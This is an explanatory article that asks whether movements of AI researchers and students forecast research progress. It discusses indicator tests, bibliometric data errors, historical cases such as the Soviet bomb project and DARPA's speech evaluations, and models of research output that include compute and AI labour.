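# Movements of researchers and students as an early sign of progress in AI capability and AI safety research

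## What talent flows are and how to tell whether they predict anything

A talent flow is the number of researchers or students who enter, leave or move between topics, employers or countries in a given period. Investors, governments and funders of safety research watch these flows in artificial intelligence (AI) because few people know how to build the most advanced systems, and their choices might give early notice of the next advance. On 1 June 2026 the news site Science Times called where researchers want to go "a better leading indicator" of important work than a company's valuation. It argued that a valuation reflects what the market concludes later, while the researchers who join a company early have read the science and can judge whether the approach is sound.

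Researchers and markets are less independent than that contrast suggests. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that top researchers consider computing power, a company's prospects and trust in its leadership, but also financial rewards, including upcoming share offerings from the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. A researcher who joins for the shares is betting on the company's valuation, as investors do. The claim could still be right, and forecasters have a standard way to check claims like it.

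### Flows and stocks

Talent flows are movements of people from study into research, from one topic to another, from a university to a company, between companies, or between countries. One hire may belong to several flows. For example, a professor who leaves a Canadian university to work on a new topic at a Californian company belongs to three. Adding the totals for different flows would therefore count some people more than once. Movement between topics is usually measured by counting new entrants, who are authors publishing on a topic for the first time, whether they are beginners or have a long record elsewhere.

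A talent stock is the number of people working on a topic, for an employer or in a country at one moment. Talent flows are the arrivals and departures that change that number. According to Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, stocks of science and technology workers show what the labour force needs, while flows show how far future supply is likely to meet that need.

A laboratory's headcount can keep rising while its ratio of arrivals to departures falls. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from the firm Zeki Data on researchers and advanced engineers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. About 12 arrived for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but by the third quarter of 2026 the ratio was roughly 2 to 1. The staff was still growing at that ratio, so headcount alone would not have revealed the sharp change.

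A change in a country's stock of researchers is also weak evidence, on its own, of who moved. The share of top AI researchers who work in China rose from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6% in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, as reported in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. Much of the rise came from Chinese researchers who stayed at home. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher in China had made the opposite journey, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

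### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

The terms "leading", "coincident" and "lagging" come from the study of business cycles. The economists Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns drew up the first modern list of indicators in the 1930s, and The Conference Board's *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* (2001) sorts its indicators by timing. Coincident indicators, such as employment and production, move with the economy. Leading indicators, such as new orders and housing permits, tend to turn before it, and lagging indicators, such as the average duration of unemployment, turn after it. Stock prices are on the leading list, which is hard to reconcile with the view that valuations reflect only the past.

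A leading indicator of research progress changes before the outcome it is meant to predict and makes the prediction more accurate. Many measures meet only the first condition. The lead time is the interval between the change in the indicator and the change in the outcome. A lagging indicator changes only after the outcome, and some talent flows seem to be lagging indicators. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) found in data on 150,000 computer scientists that publications at AI conferences predict moves to top technology firms, so in that case the research result comes before the move.

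An indicator's useful lead time is its actual lead minus the delay before the data arrive. The Conference Board reworked its indexes in 2001 because they usually reflected data two months old at publication, and it considered a gain of two weeks a great improvement. The delay can be far longer if an analyst learns of a researcher's move from the first paper written at the new employer. Even if such moves precede progress by a year, the analyst may then get no warning.

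### The predictive test

The basic test fits in one equation:

outcome(t+h) = a + b·outcome(t) + c·flow(t) + error

The forecast is made in year t for the outcome h years later. The constant a and the weights b and c come from past data. Without the flow term, the equation gives the baseline, a forecast based only on the outcome's own past. Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, use the same approach with several past values of both the outcome and the indicator.

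The term outcome(t) is needed because most things that grow this year also grow next year. If the numbers of AI papers and AI students have both risen for a decade, each will seem to predict the other. To tell whether student numbers help predict papers, a forecaster has to check whether they improve a forecast that already extends the trend in papers.

The flow is useful only if it lowers the error on new cases, which an out-of-sample test measures. A nonzero c is not enough, because under the usual fitting method an extra term can never increase the squared error on the data used for the fit, even if the term is noise. Stock and Watson describe how to imitate real forecasting with old data: fit the equation on everything up to the end of 1989, forecast the first quarter of 1990, move forward one quarter and repeat. They then divide the average squared error of the candidate forecast by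 that of the baseline, so a ratio below 1 means the candidate was more accurate.

The numbers in this example are invented. An analyst studies past research topics, each with a benchmark (a standard test scored out of 100), and fits two rules for predicting next year's best score. The baseline rule is 10 + 0.9 × current score. The rule that includes the talent flow is 6 + 0.9 × current score + 0.05 × new entrants. The analyst then applies both rules to three topics that were not used to fit them.

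| Invented topic | Score now | New entrants | Baseline forecast | Forecast with flow | Actual score next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 200 | 46 | 52 | 53 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 55 | 53 | 54 |
| C | 30 | 300 | 37 | 48 | 38 |

On topic A, the flow rule misses by 1 point and the baseline by 7. On topic B, both miss by 1. On topic C, where the most people arrived, the flow rule misses by 10 and the baseline by 1. The average squared error is 34 for the flow rule and 17 for the baseline, a ratio of 2, so the analyst should drop the flow. But if topic C had reached 45 instead of 38, the ratio would have been about 0.1, strongly favoring the flow rule. Three cases are far too few, because a test needs enough topics that no single one decides the result.

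Economists have long tested indicators like this, with discouraging results. Stock and Watson reviewed 93 articles and working papers, then tested up to 43 variables in each of seven economies over 1959–1999. A statistically significant result on the original data showed little or nothing about whether an indicator had been reliable, and indicators that worked in one period often failed in the next. For instance, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates had a strong record of predicting US growth, but several later studies found that its value as a predictor had declined since 1985. Taking the median of forecasts from many separate indicators avoided the worst of the instability, which is a reason to treat talent flow as one input among several.

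*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a regression of roughly this kind for AI workers. It maps which listed companies these workers left and joined between 2010 and 2022, and scores each company by its position in that network. The score rises when a company hires from companies that are central in the network. After adjustment for the number of AI workers, other staff and assets, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2.3% higher company value the next year, so worker flows helped predict company value beyond what the number of AI workers did.

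This supports the popular claim less than it might seem to. The outcome is valuation, the measure that researchers' choices were supposed to improve on, and the 2.3% describes companies already in the sample. The regression also leaves out each company's current value, so it lacks the baseline described above. A second analysis by Li and colleagues comes closer by pairing companies that rose sharply in the network with similar companies that did not, matched on earlier value among other things. The companies that rose were worth roughly 10% more in the years that followed. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that better business prospects may attract both talent and investors.

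### Growth in papers and breakthroughs

"Progress" can mean growth in the number of papers, or it can mean a breakthrough, a technical result with a specific date that changes what can be done. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) counted 1,206 papers at leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. The real growth is somewhat less than tenfold, since one of their five conferences did not meet in 2014. This growth in papers does not imply that breakthroughs increased at the same rate.

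If an analyst identifies new entrants by their first paper on a topic, talent flow will tend to predict the number of papers, because every entrant adds at least one by definition and most will write more. An accurate forecast of the paper count therefore doesn't show that talent flow can predict whether the topic is about to yield anything important.

Breakthroughs are harder to predict and come from fewer people. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins, has 29 named authors, too few to notice in a count of the whole field. Breakthroughs also need a different test, in which the outcome is 1 if the breakthrough happens within h years and 0 if it does not, and the forecast is a probability. The simplest baseline is the base rate, the share of all comparable cases in which a breakthrough occurs. Someone also has to define a breakthrough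 in advance, or the definition will drift towards whatever the popular topics produce.

### Hindsight selection

A Science Times article, promotional in tone, supports its claim with two successes. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, gathered leading physicists and engineers and produced the transistor in 1947. Researchers joined the rocket company SpaceX when most observers doubted that a private firm could compete in launches, and the researchers turned out to be right. Both stories are true, but people would remember them whether or not talent flows predict anything.

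To learn from such cases, an analyst needs four counts: inflows followed by a breakthrough, inflows that led nowhere, breakthroughs without an earlier inflow, and cases with neither. Anecdotes cover only the first kind. In the invented table, topic A is the case people would retell. Topic C drew 50% more people than topic A, but its results were disappointing, so hardly anyone would mention it ten years later.

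Choosing the cases before their outcomes are known would fix this problem. Science Times also names companies whose main projects have not yet succeeded or failed, including Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is trying to build a fusion machine, and Colossal Biosciences, which is trying to bring back extinct species. These companies could provide a fair test if someone wrote down now what would count as success and by what date, and added comparable companies that researchers have passed over.

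### Data sources and their errors

Most studies of research careers use bibliometric data, which are records of papers, authors, affiliations and citations. An analyst infers a move when an author's affiliation changes from one paper to the next. Robinson-Garcia, Sugimoto and colleagues (2018), in *The many faces of mobility*, did this for nearly 16 million authors over 2008–2015 and found that 3.7% had links to more than one country. Of those, 72.7% were "travelers", who added a country without giving up the first, and only the rest had clearly migrated. The method misses many moves. Almost three quarters of the authors had published just one or two papers, too few to reveal much movement, and a move doesn't appear in the data if the person publishes nothing afterward.

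Matching papers to the right people is also difficult. OpenAlex, a large open database of research papers, describes two kinds of error in its author profiles: splitting one person into several and merging several people into one. Splitting is especially harmful when tracking moves. Robinson-Garcia and colleagues note that their own matching method treats a stable affiliation as evidence that two papers share an author, so it is most likely to split people who move. This hides a real move and can also make an existing researcher look like a newcomer.

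Such errors are common. Zhou and Sun (2024), in *Evaluating authorship disambiguation quality through anomaly analysis on researchers' career transition*, looked at 5.8 million biomedical authors in OpenAlex who had been last author, the position that usually belongs to the head of a laboratory. About 62% appeared to reach it in the first year of their careers, which Zhou and Sun attribute to mistaken identities. The rate was about 40% among authors who had registered a personal identifier and more than 70% among the others. This supports their explanation, but 40% is still implausibly high and suggests that something else contributes. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, checked 900 scholars from China and 900 from the United States. In OpenAlex, 87 of the Chinese scholars and 54 of the Americans had several identities,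 while 72 of the Chinese scholars and 108 of the Americans had none. Coverage was best in information and electronics, the field nearest to AI, where OpenAlex recovered over 90% of the papers.

Accurate dates matter even more when the question is what came first. Zhao and Chen found the wrong publication year in 162 of 463 papers, and an error of one year can turn a one-year lead into a tie. Publication delay also makes a move look later than it was, which hides a real lead. Secrecy about results has the opposite effect. When a company holds back an advance, the hiring that went with it seems to have come earlier relative to the advance than it did. Nolan describes a six-month embargo at DeepMind on some strategically sensitive papers.

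Some company work is never published. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of conference papers with an author from industry has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. Yet research and engineering hiring across the sector has grown by 23% a year since 2022, according to Zeki's data in Nolan's report. Anyone relying on papers alone might conclude that researchers were leaving industry. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* explains that matching authors to employers is also least reliable for companies and small institutes. A first clean-up removed 6,191 false links to 192 organisations.

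Online career profiles cover people who do not publish, but the count depends on how a study defines an AI worker. Li and colleagues searched job titles and descriptions for 213 terms. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) applied a keyword list to 460 million US job records and found about 1.2 million AI workers, whereas Zeki follows 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Li and colleagues also classify a move by the job the worker leaves, so a physicist who takes a first job in AI does not count towards the AI flow. Their data stop at 2022, because the profiles record later job changes less completely, and so miss most of the boom that current forecasters care about.

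Employment records give firmer dates. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) compares yearly snapshots of university staff and identifies 12,207 moves by 11,535 professors. It doesn't count professors who leave for a company as movers, so its data can't be used to measure moves from universities to industry. Official statistics cover broader groups. Eurostat's science and technology workforce can include language teachers, and a new classification of occupations in 2011 may have shifted the Czech figure by as much as 10% without anyone changing jobs. Surveys can pick up a change before it happens, but they record intentions, which people may not act on. In *Before the Exodus?* (2026), Azoulay, Sadun and Scur asked 916 young biomedical scientists about their plans and found that the share likely to stay in academia had dropped by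 22 percentage points in six months.

Press reports are the quickest source and the least consistent. Keenable, a service that compiles reports automatically from web pages, produced several lists of researchers who had moved between leading AI companies. Most of the lists cover January 2025 to August 2026. One, *The talent war runs one way* (2026), has 14 moves. Another, *Talent flows out of Google DeepMind and OpenAI dominate the AI lab* (2026), has 56, partly because it covers 13 companies, counts founding a new company as a move and has no start date. Counts also differ between lists of similar scope. A third list, *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026), has 41 moves among seven companies, while another Keenable scan with the same title has 50, also among seven companies and over nearly the same months. The lists also differ on direction. The one with 14 moves shows talent flowing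 one way, into OpenAI and Anthropic, while Keenable's *Since 2025, frontier-lab talent has flowed one way* (2026), with 32 moves, shows it flowing into Meta.

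## Why movement might come before progress, cause it or follow it

Researchers may move to a topic because they know of unpublished results, because colleagues who already work on it teach and recruit them, or because its pay and prestige have risen. Whatever their reasons, their arrival may then speed up the work. These four mechanisms imply different orders of events, so dates can help tell them apart, although several may operate at once.

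### Private information

A researcher who has watched an unpublished experiment succeed can change jobs months before outsiders hear about the result. If private information drives movement, people close to the work should move before the result is public, and outsiders should arrive afterward. The early moves would help a forecaster even if they had no effect on the result.

By 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had noticed that no new papers on nuclear physics were appearing in American journals. He rightly inferred from this that the United States had a secret project, as Rudolf Peierls recounts in a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books. Flyorov wrote to Stalin in April 1942, more than three years before the first atomic test in July 1945. Some of the secrecy was deliberate. According to Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), one group of physicists had tried since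 spring 1939 to restrict knowledge of chain reactions.

The missing papers suggested that physicists had gone into secret work, but not how well that work was going. Flyorov's inference was right about the United States but mostly wrong about Germany. He believed that Germany must be building a bomb too, according to Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026). Germany had a small project but in effect decided against a bomb, as historian David Holloway explains in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

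The letter may not have changed anything either. Linda Hall Library credits it with prompting Stalin to start a bomb program, but Peierls doubted that it would have been enough alone. It is unclear whether Stalin saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Holloway describes a route through intelligence reports instead. In October 1941 a Soviet agent had passed on a British report that a bomb was feasible, but the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a feasibility project on 28 September 1942, after separate intelligence about German work reached him.

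Insiders can also misjudge what they know. *Death dust, 1941* (Wellerstein, 2014) quotes an April 1941 note by James Conant, a senior figure in American defence research. Conant thought a bomb would take a long time and did not want "too many of our limited group of able people" to work on uranium. A forecast of the next breakthrough based on where Conant wanted researchers to work would have missed the bomb.

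John W. Campbell, a science fiction editor with no access to secrets, did somewhat better. In a July 1941 magazine article, he judged America's chances in atomic research by where the leading physicists had gone. He wrote that Hitler and Mussolini had driven so many abroad that the United States now had nearly all the best theorists. One of his examples was wrong, since Niels Bohr was in occupied Denmark and not at Princeton, and Campbell expected radioactive dust rather than an atomic explosion. Wellerstein considers the article's picture of the American effort a good guess. The physicists had fled persecution, so their move was no evidence of whether a bomb would work. It mattered because it put people who could help build one in the same country.

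### Researchers as an input

Economists describe the effect of extra researchers with an idea production function:

new ideas = θ·L^λ·A^φ

"New ideas" is the amount that research adds to knowledge in a year, and L is the number of researchers. A is the stock of existing ideas or, in AI research, the quality of the algorithms. The constant θ sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, describes how well researchers work in parallel. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) explains that λ is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if existing ideas help and negative if the easy discoveries have already been made.

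*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 for the economy as a whole. With that value, a laboratory that grows from 100 researchers to 200 would produce about 68% more ideas (2^0.75 ≈ 1.68), and each researcher would produce about 16% fewer on average.

L is a stock of talent, so the movement of researchers into or out of a laboratory predicts a change in the pace of research, not the pace itself. A laboratory that hires nobody still produces ideas. If it hires 20 people and then stops, its pace should rise once they have learned the work and stay higher than it would have been without them. Departures should have the opposite effect. Under the private-information mechanism, by contrast, the result would arrive even if nobody moved. Natural experiments can separate the two mechanisms because they move people for reasons unrelated to how promising the research is.

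Adding researchers does not always lead to faster percentage growth. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives a growth rate of θ·L^λ·A^(φ−1), which falls as A rises if φ is below 1 and L stays the same. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses values equivalent to φ = −1.4. With those values, once technology has doubled, the economy needs about nine times as many researchers to keep technology growing at the same percentage rate. Researchers could therefore keep moving into a topic while progress slowed, even if each new researcher contributed.

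A more basic weakness is that L counts everyone equally. Tadepalli points out that under such a model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, which seems implausible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes a similar point about mediocre researchers and geniuses. If this is right, the total number of moves is a poor guide to progress, and a forecaster needs to know who moved.

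### Contagion

People also enter a topic because those already working on it teach them. Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, adapted an epidemic model to describe this process. It sorts people into four groups:

- S, susceptible: people who might take up the topic.
- E, exposed: people who have met the idea and are learning to use it, but have not yet published on it.
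- I, infected: authors who publish on the topic and can pass it on.
- R, recovered: authors who have stopped publishing on it.

N is the total of all four. The equations give the rate at which each group changes:

dS/dt = ΛN − βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − κE − ρEI/N

dI/dt = κE + ρEI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

The term ΛN adds new people to the susceptible pool. Each active author makes β effective contacts a year, and a fraction S/N of those contacts are with susceptible people, so βSI/N people begin learning each year. Learners start to publish at rate κ, after an average apprenticeship of 1/κ years. The term ρEI/N represents learners who start sooner because of further contact with authors. Authors stop publishing on the topic at rate γ, after an average of 1/γ years.

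Suppose, with invented numbers, that a community has 1,000 members and β is 1. With 100 active authors and 900 susceptible people, 90 people start learning in a year. With 300 authors and 600 susceptible people, 180 do. With 600 authors but only 200 susceptible people, the number drops to 120. Entry accelerates and then slows as fewer susceptible people remain, which produces the S-shaped growth curve seen in many fields.

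Bettencourt and colleagues fitted the model to six fields. The last column is β/γ, the average number of people one author recruits.

| Field | Apprenticeship (years) | Time active (years) | Recruits per author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 5.0 | 4.8 | 64 |
| Cosmic strings | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Prions and scrapie | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| H5N1 influenza | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 2.0 | 10 | 9.7 |
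| Quantum computing | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

If ideas spread by contagion, most entrants arrive years after a topic's founding result. The size of the exposed group is useful for predicting the number of papers, since its members will soon publish, but it does little to predict breakthroughs, because no term in the equations depends on whether the idea is correct. For example, cosmic strings and inflation were rival explanations of how structure formed in the early universe, and the model fitted both equally well. By 2008 measurements favored inflation, and the rate at which new authors took up cosmic strings was declining but still hundreds a year.

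Quantum computing may be a case of people moving first, but the evidence is weak. In the best-fitting model, the field's susceptible pool grows from 1990, while papers began to rise faster than new authors only around 1994–1995, as researchers found new algorithms and experimental methods. However, Bettencourt and colleagues chose the 1990 start because it fitted the data, and they acknowledge that other models might also work.

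The close fits are weaker evidence for contagion than they seem. The model has nine adjustable numbers for each field, including the starting size of each group, and the data are cumulative author counts, which form a smooth curve that can't fall. Many wrong models would probably fit such a curve well. Also, all six fields had already grown, so the sample contains no topic that attracted a few people and was then abandoned.

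*A Population Model for the Academic Ecosystem* (Wu, Venkatramanan and Chiu, 2015) offers more direct evidence from 1.3 million computer science authors. In 2009 about 78% of first-time authors wrote with someone who had published earlier, up from 9% in 1960, when the field was new and had few established authors. This is what we would expect if the field grew by contagion, but supervisors often co-write their students' papers, whatever attracted the students to the field. About half of newcomers never published again after their first year, so a count of new entrants greatly overstates how many people a field will keep.

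News can also spread without personal contact. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (Vitanov and Ausloos, 2012) distinguishes word-of-mouth models from broadcasting models, in which mass media spread the idea. If a famous result reaches everyone at once, interest should jump soon after the announcement, whereas interest that spreads by word of mouth should build slowly.

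### Pay and fame

A breakthrough can raise salaries, and higher salaries can attract students who will not finish their training for years. In 1976 the economist Richard Freeman applied a cobweb model to the supply of engineers. Students choose a degree based partly on today's starting salary, but their own salary will depend on how many others made the same choice. A shortage therefore leads to a glut, which lowers salaries, discourages the next students and leads to another shortage.

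In an invented example, 50,000 engineers graduate each year on a starting salary of $100,000. Every extra 1,000 graduates lower that salary by $1,000, and every extra $1,000 of salary attracts 500 more students, who graduate four years later. A technical advance then raises the starting salary employers will offer for any given number of graduates by $30,000.

| Years after the advance | Graduates | Starting salary |
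|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | $130,000 |
| 4 | 65,000 | $115,000 |
| 8 | 57,500 | $122,500 |
| 12 | 61,250 | $118,750 |

The numbers gradually settle at 60,000 graduates and $120,000. The largest graduating class arrives four years after the advance that attracted it, so student numbers are a lagging indicator here. By year 8 the number of graduates has fallen, even though the technology has not changed since year 0.

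Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen replied in 2004 that engineering students look ahead. They found that enrolment responds strongly to expected career prospects, and that students don't make the repeated forecasting mistakes that a cobweb requires. In the example, students with perfect foresight would expect a salary of $120,000, so 60,000 would graduate in year 4 and the cycle would never start.

The disagreement affects what a forecaster can learn from enrolment. If students react to current pay, a rise in enrolment reflects demand that everyone can already see. If they look ahead, enrolment reflects their forecast of future demand and could rise before demand does. Even then, students would be forecasting jobs, and they could be right about the number of jobs in AI without knowing which technical advance comes next.

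Fame and government priorities can produce the same delay. Holloway estimates that the Soviet atomic project had about 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945. After the bombing of Hiroshima showed that the weapon worked, Stalin made the project a top priority, and by 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction. These people moved because of Stalin's orders, not salaries, and some of the miners and builders were prisoners. The expansion followed one breakthrough, the American bomb, but began before another, the first Soviet test in August 1949, and helped make that test possible.

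### When computing power and AI also do research

AI researchers need computing power, or compute, to test their ideas, but the simple idea production function leaves it out. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add it by replacing L with a combination of labour and research compute. How much an extra researcher contributes then depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies increase their compute per worker by about σ%. When σ is above 1, compute can largely replace people. When it is below 1, a shortage of either limits what the other can achieve, and at zero, extra people add nothing without extra compute. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed that σ was 1 in its main model.

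Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared changes in compute per employee with changes in the ratio of wages to compute prices. They measured compute both as a raw amount and by how many experiments near the size of the largest models it could pay for. The second measure accounts for these experiments becoming more expensive as models grow.

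| Data used | σ, raw compute | σ, large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Excluding 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

In most versions, people and compute are good substitutes when the measure is raw compute, but when it is large experiments, σ is close to zero, so each is of little use without the other. The main estimate for large experiments is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Whitfill and Wu call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but changing how they calculate compute prices moves the raw-compute estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1.

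The data can't settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong because of it. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research. I would therefore not rely on either estimate.

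Any forecast based on talent flow should also account for compute. If large experiments are the bottleneck, researchers who join a company without enough compute will add little. Compute may also explain why people move, since Axios reports that top researchers consider it when choosing an employer. A company's chips could then both attract researchers and speed up its progress, and all of that progress would seem to come from the researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes a related problem, which is that past data can't easily separate the effects of software and compute because the two improved together. The transformer, the design behind most language models, brings large gains when training compute is high but fairly small ones when it is low.

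AI systems that do research make human headcounts even less informative. Whitfill and Wu model a future AI that can fully replace a human researcher, and count each copy a company can run as an additional researcher. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and AI copies equal to another 4,000. If 100 humans leave, the company loses 10% of its human researchers but only 2% of its research labour. With λ = 0.75 and no compute bottleneck, the flow of ideas falls by about 1.5%, compared with 7.6% if the company had no AI researchers.

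Humans have a larger role in Tadepalli's model because AI can do only some research tasks, and the remaining tasks limit total research output. If AI could do half of the tasks, and one task substitutes for another as easily as Tadepalli assumes, even unlimited AI labour would raise research capacity to only about six times what the humans could achieve alone. That limit is proportional to the number of humans, so once AI labour is abundant, losing 10% of them would again cut the flow of ideas by about 7.6%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise warns that human labour could become a bottleneck if AI agents can help with only parts of the research process.

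It is hard to establish how much research AI already does. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it contributed nothing before 2025, though they considered 2024 a borderline case. Leading companies now report that AI speeds up their research, but Tadepalli notes that they publish different statistics and that no common measure exists. The best independent evidence concerns what AI can do. The evaluator METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled human. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. These results show that AI can do a growing range of research work, but they don't measure what share of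 that work companies give it.

Tadepalli also simulated AI progress with compute and the number of human researchers both fixed, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of runs. This estimate is very uncertain, mainly because researchers disagree about how quickly AI is becoming more efficient. But in those runs, a forecaster who watched only human talent flows would have no warning of the acceleration.

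## Do authors move into a research topic before it grows?

Talent flow can be a leading indicator of a topic's growth only if the topic attracts unusually many new entrants while its output is still unremarkable. Several bibliometric studies describe something like this, looking back at topics that had already succeeded. Other studies make forecasts for every topic in science at once, mostly without counting authors.

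Researchers don't agree on what an emerging topic is. Wang (2017), in *A Bibliometric Model for Identifying Emerging Research Topics*, sorts the existing indicators into five types: the number of papers, the central papers in a group, citation links, new terms, and changes in the number of authors. Wang's own definition requires novelty, fast growth, coherence and scientific impact, so nobody can apply it until the growth has happened. Wang also notes that most quantitative studies measure topics that somebody has already identified as emerging.

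### New authors and new words

The most direct evidence that authors move first comes from four topics in two journals, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (1982–2009) and *Scientometrics* (1978–2009). The topics were nanotechnology, RNA interference (a process by which cells silence particular genes), the h-index (a measure of a researcher's citation record) and the journal impact factor. New authors arrived first, then the papers began to cite a wider mix of disciplines, and after that the frequency of particular words jumped.

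Much of the gap between the new authors and the bursts may arise because one paper is enough to identify a new author, whereas a word can't burst until many papers use it. Suppose a topic has one paper in its first year, doubles every year, and needs 64 papers a year to register as a burst. New authors will appear six years before the burst, even if they had no idea that the topic would grow. The choice of journals also affects who counts as new. A chemist who has worked on nanotechnology for a decade looks like a new author the first time one of these journals publishes the work.

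At least for the h-index, the new authors came after the breakthrough but before the topic's vocabulary spread. The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the index in 2005, so nobody could have published on it earlier.

The larger problem is hindsight selection, since all four topics were known successes. Studying only successes lets an analyst estimate what share of them had an early influx of authors, but a forecaster needs to know what share of topics with an influx go on to grow. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 topics take off, and that 90 of those 100 had an early influx. If 10% of the other 9,900 topics also had one, there would be 990 false alarms, and a topic with an influx would have only about an 8% chance of taking off. That is higher than the base rate of 1%, but far below the 90% that an analyst might infer from the successes alone.

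### Speech researchers and the US government's evaluations

*Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky, 2012) tracks how researchers moved between topics. It uses about 13,000 papers by 11,000 authors from the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on processing language by computer. It traces authors from 1980 to 2008, leaving out earlier years because they have few papers.

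A statistical model sorted the papers' vocabulary into 100 topics. Two senior researchers then named the topics and removed 27 that had no real subject, such as one made up of pronouns. A paper belonged to a topic if at least 10% of it came from that topic, and an author belonged to every topic their papers did. Anderson and colleagues divided the period into windows of about three years and built a matrix for each pair of consecutive windows. The entry in row i and column j is the number of people who published on topic i in the earlier window and on topic j in the later one.

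These entries measure overlap as well as movement. Someone who worked on both parsing and translation throughout adds one to the flow in each direction without having moved. Anderson and colleagues therefore learn more from the overall pattern than from any single entry. They grouped topics that gained and lost authors at similar times into nine clusters, then averaged the flows between clusters.

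The pattern changed sharply in 1989, when authors began moving into a cluster of topics sponsored by the US government. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was supporting public evaluations in which research groups tested their systems on the same task. At the Message Understanding Conferences, systems had to find facts about events in a text and enter them in a template, and only researchers who took part in the evaluation could attend. In the Air Travel Information System evaluations, people spoke to a computer in English to ask about flights and fares. DARPA also ran workshops from 1989 to 1994 to bring speech and language researchers together, and strongly encouraged the researchers it funded to participate.

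By 1992–1994 the government topics dominated the flows of authors between topics, but a few people were starting to move into two newer clusters built on probability and statistics. Some of them came directly from the Message Understanding Conferences, and their early statistical work was largely about how to run experiments and measure accuracy. Authors from the same conferences later took up named entity recognition, the task of finding names of people, places and organizations in text. By 2002–2007 statistical methods were central to the field, and authors were moving from them into machine translation and sentiment analysis.

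The evaluations brought in people who then helped move the field from hand-written linguistic rules to statistics, so their arrival looks like an early sign of a major change. However, a forecaster in 1992 would have had trouble recognizing it. The largest flow of researchers was into the evaluation topics themselves, which the field largely stopped publishing on once the evaluations ended, and the flow that mattered most in the long run was still small.

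Many of the newcomers later left. Anderson and colleagues looked at the 50 most prolific authors who first appeared in the archive in 1989. Half of them were speech recognition researchers, and 16 of those 25 never published at ACL conferences after the evaluations. The other nine stayed, mostly by adapting their research to written language. Some of the 25 may not have changed topic in 1989, because a speech researcher who presented the same work as before at a DARPA workshop would appear in the archive as a new entrant.

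Retention followed a similar pattern. Anderson and colleagues calculated retention by dividing the number of people who published in both of two neighboring time windows by the number who published in either. If 100 people publish in one window, 120 in the next and 60 in both, retention is 60/160, or 37.5%. Among authors with at least ten papers, retention jumped when the evaluations began and dropped when they ended, though it stayed above its earlier level.

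Anderson and colleagues presume that funding caused the jump, and the departures support this explanation. If speech researchers had come because they privately knew that statistical methods were about to transform language processing, most of them should have stayed. Instead, they left at about the time the program ended. Funding was also an earlier signal than author counts. DARPA had to plan and announce its evaluations before anyone could write papers about them, so a forecaster who read the announcements would have known about the inflow before it appeared in the counts.

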